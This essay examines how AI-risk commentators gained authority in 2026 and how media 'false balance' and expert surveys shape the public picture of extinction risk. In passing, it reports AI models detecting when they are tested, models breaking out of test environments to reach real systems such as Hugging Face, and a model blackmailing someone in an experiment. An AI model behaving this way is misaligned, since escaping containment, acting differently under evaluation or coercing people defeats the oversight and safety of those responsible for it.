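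On November 13, 2026, three days before the Christiano episode, Patel announced that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that by 2030 it would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

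Patel starts with mathematics, where in about three years AI went from adding unreliably to solving some of the most famous open problems. This progress came mainly on well-defined questions whose answers a computer can check. Patel argues that AI research is full of such questions, since researchers can test whether a new method trains a model more efficiently without a deep theory of why it works. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. They concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

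Many people objected, and Patel answered them eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One commenter asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel said he used it daily, but that it was "debatable" whether he had a real job. Cindy Wu raised a stronger objection. She argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, because systems learn to score well without gaining the ability the score was meant to track. Patel replied that some measures capture general progress well, such as how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen.

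Patel also described a study he had paid for, in which a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. Patel estimated that the study used tens of thousands of dollars of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. By paying for an experiment and answering critics in public, he did more than repeat what his guests told him. This is better evidence that he is competent to judge how fast AI will improve than the size of his audience or his place on TIME's list, though it doesn't show whether his new forecast is more accurate than the old one.

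Patel's forecast is not independent of the people he interviews. He thanked Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, and one of his examples came from conversations with Douglas. Learning from the specialists he meets makes a podcaster a better forecaster, but someone who read Patel's essay and then heard Kokotajlo two weeks later did not get two separate assessments.

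Patel's role in the interviews changed as well. In 2023 he spent hours giving Yudkowsky reasons for doubt. He opened the episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil by saying that he and Christiano had already explained why superintelligence might come soon, and asked Erdil why he thought it was unlikely. He then asked Kokotajlo to defend the higher estimate, so both guests had to give reasons. But by then Patel had taken a public position on the question, and a listener who hadn't read his essay could easily have mistaken him for a neutral moderator.

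## How did one resignation in 2026 create new public authorities on AI risk?

Jacob Coxon became a public voice on AI in about a day, whereas Dwarkesh Patel had interviewed people for years before other shows invited him on as an AI expert. On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Reporters, broadcasters and politicians soon cited both men.

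### From the post to the White House

- On the evening of September 8, California time, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story based on an interview with Coxon, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also ran. Coxon posted his seven-part thread 18 minutes later, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an article on a personal blog. Hubinger replied that night.
- By the next morning the thread had more than 100 million views. NPR, Axios and the Associated Press all covered it on September 9. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the guest was Amrith Ramkumar, who had written the Journal's story.
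- Also on September 9, Geoffrey Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". She replied, "Wow. Oh my god."
- By September 10, Coxon had been on CNN with Anderson Cooper. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.
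- On September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The first post in the thread had 169 million views by then.
- On September 29, President Trump met AI executives at the White House while some people were calling for a slowdown.
- By October 7, Coxon had appeared on PBS himself, and the British magazine *Prospect* used a still from the broadcast to illustrate an essay about him.

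The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, because X counts views, and one person can account for several views.

Some of the political response would have come anyway. The Journal reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill the week before to ban superintelligence and pause the development of new models, while the Associated Press wrote that Sanders would introduce one soon. Either way, he had made up his mind before Coxon resigned. In May a guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast Emily Bender makes with Alex Hanna, was already lamenting his "descent into doomerism". Sanders could now cite Coxon in support of a position he already held. Cruz's reaction is better evidence that the thread reached politicians who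 weren't already campaigning on the issue.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon had studied mathematics and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. Of the four questions behind "AI risk", this experience is most relevant to how current systems work. He also saw up close how fast they were improving. His experience is less relevant to whether people can control much more capable systems, the problem Hubinger worked on, and has very little relevance to what governments should do. Coxon had views on those questions too, and wrote that the solution might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

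Coxon had worked in the industry for about three years, only four months of them at Anthropic. The journalist Karl Bode stressed the four months and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks when he introduced Coxon in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026). But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic with no reason to inflate Coxon's credentials, thought it absurd to call him entry-level. Marcus pointed out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI (Marcus, 2026).

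Marcus also drew a useful distinction between the claims Coxon was in a position to make and those that were speculative or outside his expertise. He wrote that the media rarely separated the two.

Coxon reported what he had heard and seen at work. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, and that colleagues talked about "crunchtime" and "endgame". He also said that models could detect when someone was testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Several people backed up his account of what colleagues believe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he agreed in *One resignation turned the embers of AI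 fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) that a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, shared Coxon's views.

He told the Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. So his charge that neither company was "acting responsibly" was mainly a criticism of racing at all. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, a word readers usually associate with someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing.

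His forecasts need a different kind of support from what he could observe at work, because they are about the future. He told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and wrote on X that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". Three years of training models may have made him better at guessing how capable the next ones will be, but whether those models escape control also depends on safeguards, what the models try to do and how people respond.

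The most quoted sentence in the thread combined the two. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. This is testimony about what the developers believe, and it can be true even if they are wrong. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) stresses the word "could", which people easily drop when they repeat such a warning as a date. Marcus also dropped it, in a title denying that AI is "going to" kill everyone by 2030.

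Coxon's motives are easier to assess than his forecasts. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had little to gain by exaggerating the power of its technology. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a ban on more capable models would probably hurt that company. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be mistaken. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, went further and treated the resignation itself as a reason for alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

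### Hubinger's estimate

As Anthropic's head of alignment science, Hubinger was better placed than Coxon to discuss control and would know whether the company had a plan for it. He replied that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to get one. His admission is more credible because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has no obvious reason to want a senior employee to say this.

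In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) told readers on the first morning that the figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate. Hubinger at least made the outcome clear by writing "kill all humans". Lambert gave him credit for this, because people often use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

However, coverage blurred the two men's timeframes. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which normally means ten years, while Coxon wrote about the end of this decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presents both men and Marks as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The summary of paddo's post applies those words to Hubinger's figure. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the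 risk is spread evenly, but nobody can work out his estimate for 2030 from what he posted.

The science writer Philip Ball complained in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which looked "plucked out of thin air". Ball was right that someone should have asked, though a person can reasonably give a probability for something that has never happened, such as human extinction. Derbyshire was interviewing Hinton and could have asked him what would make the figure 10% rather than 1%. Instead, she gave a stunned reply that showed viewers how to feel about the number without helping them understand the reasons for it.

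### Why did this warning spread when others hadn't?

Several insiders had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers, and told The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned a year later. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) compared these cases in the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The table adds paddo's later count for Coxon.

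| Person | Left | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | General AI may come much sooner than he had thought | No comparable figure (newspaper interview) |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

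Neither insider status nor the drama of resigning can explain the difference, because all four were insiders who resigned, and Coxon was the least senior of them. Both may still have been necessary. A professor who posted the same seven messages would have had no colleagues' private fears to report.

Lichtenberg probably underestimates how much the wording mattered. Coxon told people that AI could kill them and gave a rough timeframe. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but in the line he quotes, Leike complains about priorities, which a reader could take as an internal dispute. Sharma wrote about a "whole series of interconnected crises", including bioterrorism as well as AI, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called the warning "cryptic".

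Paddo offers another explanation for the thread's reach, that colleagues confirmed the story. Earlier resignations met with silence from inside the company, whereas Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon within hours and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". This would make the thread more newsworthy, since a reporter could write about several people instead of one who had quit. It is less clear that the replies caused the thread's reach, because a post that is already spreading also attracts more replies. Alarmed insiders had also backed each other in public before, most visibly in the May 2023 statement on extinction.

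Coxon had also prepared the announcement. He gave the Journal its exclusive in advance, and paddo reports that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects Coxon had asked safety groups to help spread it, but considers this normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected the result. Hinton had also arranged to speak through a major newspaper, so planning alone doesn't distinguish Coxon from him.

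Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was five months old and data centers were not a political issue. In polls, American opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. The polls did not measure fear of extinction, though, and someone can be angry about an electricity bill without having that fear.

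Events over the summer are a more direct explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In one case, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. After these incidents, a warning about losing control of AI was much easier to believe in September than in February.

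Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see others hold it. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. With only four cases, which differ in many ways, nobody can say how much each cause contributed, but the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is a better judge of AI risk than Leike or Sharma.

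Hinton's case also shows that reach and lasting authority are different. No post about his departure drew 169 million views, yet *Newsnight* asked him three years later to assess someone else's estimate. Whether producers still call Coxon in 2029 will depend partly on whether he has anything new to tell them. He has said he is leaving the industry, so he will see less of it from now on.

### The dispute over reliable voices

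In a later *Prospect* article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that there had been dismayingly little examination of where the claims came from, and that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. In an example from his earlier article, CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, and Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face hack, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said the hack was possible because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and left the models a route to the internet. An interviewer who knew this could have asked Coxon whether the episode showed uncontrollable AI or careless engineering.

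One counterargument is that an insider's testimony is still evidence. Axios conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that ignoring them would be reckless because these people see models the public hasn't seen. This is a good reason to listen to them about what the models can do, but a weaker one to listen to them about extinction, since Coxon offered CNN nothing on that subject that outsiders didn't already have.

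The standfirst of Ball's earlier article goes too far the other way, with the claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Lambert thinks that working at these companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgment. But he admits that many of the same people have been right "again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and better at forecasting it than he was. That record is a reason to take their next forecast of capabilities seriously, but only a weak reason to trust them about extinction.

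Bender, whom Ball quotes, objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The descriptions of Hubinger and Coxon show what she might mean. Stanciuc called Hubinger a "serving executive", while Ball called him an engineer and, along with Coxon, a "mere foot soldier". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes Coxon as both an engineer and a researcher, and *Prospect* describes him as junior. Writers who took the warning seriously tended to give the men a higher rank than writers who didn't. None of these labels shows which questions either man had worked on. The usual reliance on industry sources made this worse, because a job at Anthropic was enough for someone to be treated as an expert on everything from pretraining to treaties.

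Defenders of the warning also point out that senior scientists agreed with it, which answers the complaint that the panic rested on one junior employee. Sanders told *Newsnight* that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were worried, and mentioned Hinton's Nobel Prize. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution" two days before Coxon resigned. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

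However, these people didn't all endorse the same claim. Someone can sign a letter about pacing without believing that extinction has a 10% chance. Their judgments also weren't fully independent, since many of them work together and read the same arguments. Hinton left the industry three years ago and has his own technical grounds for concern, so his opinion adds more than another Anthropic employee's would. But he reached his published figure of 10–20% partly by allowing for what other people think, including Hubinger's colleagues. "Not unreasonable" is also a modest endorsement, which someone who thought the true figure was 3% could give.

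Josh Marshall, the editor of the political site Talking Points Memo, tried to find someone he could trust. His September article there, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, had recommended Marcus to readers as a "highly respected" skeptic. In October, his *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* examined the movements behind much of the alarm, including effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. A friend replied that a risk can be real even if the people warning about it are strange, and sent him a report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government.

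In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall writes that RAND looked like an independent authority, but its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and institutes close to them. He distrusted their values and thinking, and concluded that he didn't know who the reliable narrators were.

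Tracing the footnotes was a good test of independence, and more than most commentators attempted, but it doesn't show that the cited work is wrong. Specialists in a small field cite the same few people whether or not the field is sound, and Marshall gave no example of a mistaken argument that RAND had borrowed. He agreed with his friend that the risks might be real, and thought RAND's main proposals sensible, including giving decisions about AI to publicly accountable institutions.

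Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, cared less about who was talking about AI risk than about what they were discussing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), she argued that the public was being asked to choose between apocalypse and redemption and to ignore data centers and "AI war machines", while executives got rich. Bode thought the press was overlooking the collapse of the regulators meant to protect the public. Both are present-harms critics, but others on the left disagreed. On the same day, *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which told readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively".

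Lennard assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other, which doesn't fit the events of 2026 neatly. Opposition to data centers had been growing for months before Coxon's thread, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction. If Lichtenberg is right that this anger helped the thread spread, concern about a present harm made people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. Finding out whether the warning then drew attention away from data centers would take a count of the coverage before and after September 8.

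## When does quoting both sides of the AI risk debate mislead?

Josh Marshall looked for reliable voices on AI risk and was left unsure whom to trust. A reporter with the same problem can quote someone from each side and let the audience decide. That is fair if the dispute is about values or if experts are evenly divided. Otherwise it can create false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favors one.

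### Climate change in American newspapers

The best-studied case is climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) randomly sampled 636 news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times*. They found 340 that were relevant to whether people were contributing to the warming, and sorted these by how they treated that question.

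Just over half of the articles (52.65%) gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation explains all of it. Another 35.29% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the human contribution.

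To call the first group biased, the Boykoffs needed a separate measure of what scientists thought. They used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-sponsored body that reviews climate research. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage matched the science. Balanced stories became dominant from 1990, even though the IPCC grew more confident, because the issue had become political and a small group of skeptics had become prominent in the news.

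Some of the climate skeptics had help from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups, which drafted a plan in 1998 to train sympathetic scientists in public relations. They intended to measure its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

Reporters had their own reason to go along with this. The Boykoffs quote the media researchers Dunwoody and Peters, who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks" because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to find out who is right. Journalists covering AI have the same problem.

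The Boykoffs also found that 78.20% of 367 newspaper stories gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent measures against warming. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. A blog post, *Boykoff revisited* (2008), objects that this confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. The objection is a good one, because physicists can show that people are warming the planet, but how much to spend on preventing it is partly a matter of values. The Boykoffs' finding about coverage of the causes is therefore stronger than their finding about coverage of possible action.

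### What readers take from two quotations

A content analysis can't show whether balanced stories mislead anyone. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, using the real votes of a panel of leading economists. In an online experiment, each of 393 people saw one statement about economics and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

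The panel overwhelmingly agreed with two of the statements, including one about a carbon tax (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). It was divided on the other two, including one about the minimum wage (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

On the statements with strong support, reading the two comments made people think the economists agreed much less, even though the percentages were on the same screen. People were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments barely changed how much agreement people saw.

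Koehler found a similar but fairly small effect with film reviews, about 0.3 standard deviations in two experiments and about 0.6 in a third, where people had to read each excerpt to rate it. He suggests that the effect could be stronger in real news, where a lively quotation gets more attention than a background statistic. In earlier studies he describes, newspaper articles that included the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain.

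He offers several possible explanations but did not test them against each other. Readers may not sufficiently consider that somebody picked the dissenter on purpose. Two opposing comments may also lead them to assume that experts are split about evenly into two camps.

If experts on AI risk are divided, Koehler's results suggest that quoting one from each side will do little to change how divided they seem. But the economists in his study could only agree, disagree or be uncertain, whereas a p(doom) can be anything from 0% to 100%. Two quotations can therefore mislead readers about where most experts stand, even if readers correctly understand that the experts disagree. Also, none of the comments in Koehler's study represented the 27% of economists who were uncertain about the minimum wage.

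### Why AI risk is a different case

Koehler puts support for human-caused warming at about 97%, both in scientific reports and among experts. No survey has found nearly that much agreement with either side of the debate about AI catastrophe. The claims also differ because climate scientists were explaining a temperature rise they had already measured, while a p(doom) is a forecast of something that has never happened.

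AI also has no equivalent of the IPCC's long series of assessments. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites its brief on what the Hugging Face hack shows about the risk of losing control. But one brief about one incident can't give a reporter an expert consensus to check claims against, as the three major IPCC reports published by 2001 did for the Boykoffs.

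Some campaigners write as though a consensus already exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins with "Experts agree" and then warns about AI that can build itself. A list of signatures shows that the signers agree with each other, but it can't show what share of experts agree with them, because nobody knows how many would have refused to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper that also looks for ways to restrain AI, predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts would now find "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent.

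People also dispute whose opinions to count. A reader could discount safety researchers, who probably chose their field because they were already worried, or machine-learning researchers, many of whom, as Field found, don't know the basic arguments. Both objections are reasonable, and each leads to a different estimate of what "experts" think.

### What the surveys found

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on a survey from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in several ways, including a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half gave 5% or less,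 and a minority with very high figures pulled the mean up.

The survey answers depended on how the question was worded. EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* gives means from 9% to 19.4% for seemingly similar questions. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. If 51.4% did so for one wording, the median for that wording was at least 10%, which is at least twice the 5% that people usually quote.

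The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they put in more effort than most survey respondents, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

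In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of this happening by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. The post doesn't give the number of experts who answered, the response rate or the spread of their answers, so readers can't tell how many experts gave very low or very high estimates.

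Two smaller surveys show how much the results depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly changed version of the 2023 question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* sums up its forecasters as "junior AI professionals". The table also includes a figure from *The Economics of p(doom)* for Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

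| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Mostly junior AI professionals | "Extremely bad" results of human-level AI, such as extinction | Three-quarters gave more than 10% |
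| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about extinction, so its high estimates are no surprise. The LEAP figures are harder to compare with the 2023 ones because LEAP's definition includes disasters that most people would survive, but leaves out a future in which people survive but are not in control.

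Turning the LEAP figures into a single estimate would also require knowing how likely rapid progress is. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance by 2030, but one reader argued that the post had misreported those answers.

Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could favor a slowdown without expecting a catastrophe, since a 5% chance of extinction would be reason enough for many people.

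### A program with two guests

Suppose a television program books one guest who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95% and another who puts it at 1%. A viewer who trusts them equally may conclude that experts put the chance near the midpoint, 48%, although the median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

Most of the researchers must have given a figure below the program's midpoint of 48%, because the survey's mean was only 16.2%. If 34% of them had answered 48% and everyone else zero, the mean would already have been slightly higher than that. So no more than about a third can have answered 48% or higher. By the same reasoning, no more than 17% can have answered 95% or higher. The guest who said 1% is much closer to the median in percentage points, but 1% is still only a fifth of the median, a large difference when the outcome is extinction.

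Viewers of the program also can't tell how many experts are unsure. One guest is almost certain that catastrophe will happen, and the other is almost certain that it won't. At least 37.8% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and no more than 17% can have put it at 95% or more, so at least a fifth were in between. A LEAP expert who says 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is fast would also fit badly into this debate.

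The midpoint depends on which guests the producer books. Even if no expert changed their mind, replacing the first guest with someone whose estimate is 20% would move the midpoint from 48% to 10.5%.

Choosing guests from the best-known names makes it harder to represent the middle of the field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven prominent people. Only LeCun's is below 10%, and the median is about 20%. In the 2023 survey, between 49% and 62% of researchers gave less than 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A producer relying only on this list would have only LeCun to represent those researchers.

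Inviting people who disagree strongly can still be worthwhile. Field found two camps among experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. A good debate between them can explain why the estimates differ so much. It misleads when the presenter implies that each guest represents half the field, or that the truth probably lies halfway between them.

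### Who gets too much room?

One complaint is that alarmed voices get more room than their support among experts justifies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes this complaint about *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that reached theaters in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks leading figures in AI whether he should be afraid for his child. The film features Yudkowsky and other alarmed speakers, enthusiasts for the technology, present-harms critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and the heads of three leading AI companies.

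In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt argues that putting Yudkowsky next to Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, isn't balance. She says the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, but cites no survey or other measure of expert opinion. The 2023 survey supports a narrower version of her complaint, since someone who is nearly certain of extinction is far from the typical researcher. But someone who gives it a 10% chance is not, and both may seem alarmed in a film.

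Her better point is that the film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the alarmed and the enthusiastic, and ends with his call to action. But his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging among people worried about extinction from AI. Filmmakers who choose the two extremes also decide who looks moderate, just as a producer who books two guests decides where the midpoint is.

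Weiss-Blatt also found claims that nobody in the film challenged. A safety researcher said that an Anthropic model had learned to blackmail someone "on its own", although Anthropic's researchers had tried hundreds of prompts to get that result. Weiss-Blatt challenged a claim by the journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the industry, that data centers might leave people without drinking water. Both claims needed checking, and adding a speaker from the other side would not have corrected either of them.

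Other reviewers liked the film more. By Weiss-Blatt's own account, they consistently praised it as timely, wide-ranging and unusually well connected, and most often complained that Roher was too gentle with his guests. One thought the film let both alarmed speakers and enthusiasts make extreme predictions for so long, with so little challenge, that the first half was like "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

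People who are worried about AI make the opposite complaint, that journalists still give skeptics equal time although the evidence is turning against them. They can point to several developments in 2026:

- The July open letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them.
- In September, after Coxon's resignation, Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.
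- By then, a series of incidents and warnings had pushed self-improving AI into the center of public debate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

AI has also progressed faster than many specialists predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that AI test scores had exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations.

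This is strong evidence against skeptics who said that AI would improve slowly, but weaker evidence on whether people can control AI. In LEAP's forecasts, the median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts that progress is rapid and still puts the risk at 1% therefore disagrees with the median expert, but isn't comparable to a scientist who denies that people are warming the planet.

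If a large majority of experts came to agree on the risk, giving skeptics half the time would become false balance in the Boykoffs' sense. Their study suggests journalists might not notice, because American papers' coverage of global warming became more balanced while the scientific consensus was growing stronger.

Critics who focus on AI's present harms object to the format itself. They don't fit between a guest who puts the risk at 95% and one who puts it at 1%, because their concern, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports, is with problems such as discrimination, privacy and labor rights. If Koehler is right that two opposing comments make people see only two camps, the audience may not notice that these critics are missing.

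*The AI Doc* at least let some of these critics speak. But adding them to a debate about extinction would still mean asking them a question that other people chose. A program could widen the question by including smaller disasters, as LEAP did. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. That is much more likely than the global catastrophe in the same survey, but neither forecast counts discrimination or lost privacy.

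### Reporting where expert opinion lies

The main alternative to quoting both sides equally is weight-of-evidence reporting. Dunwoody, quoted by Koehler, asks journalists to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and to report that to their audience, while still noting that others disagree. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have given similar advice.

There is some evidence that stating the expert consensus helps. In experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed the expert consensus. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the two comments still misled Koehler's readers even though they had the exact percentages in front of them.

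With AI risk, the journalist first has to decide which survey to use. A low response rate can skew the results if worried researchers are more or less likely to reply than others. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk above 10%, roughly what Field reports for the AI Impacts survey. Researchers with that view would make up 25% of everyone contacted if they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, and 57% if they were half as likely.

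AI Impacts says it worked hard to reduce this bias, and contrasts its 15% response rate with the 4% for a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Although it is comparing its own work with a rival's, the difference is real. Still, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of wording. A journalist could use the same survey to make experts sound calm, by truthfully reporting a median of 5%, or frightened, by truthfully reporting that half gave at least 10%.

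Journalists can still use surveys if they say what was asked and who answered. A presenter introducing the guest who puts the risk at 95% could say, "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of those who answered one question put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or less, and more than a third put it at 10% or more. Most of the researchers contacted didn't reply." In about 15 seconds, viewers would learn that the guest's estimate is unusually high, that concern about the risk is common, and that the survey has limits.

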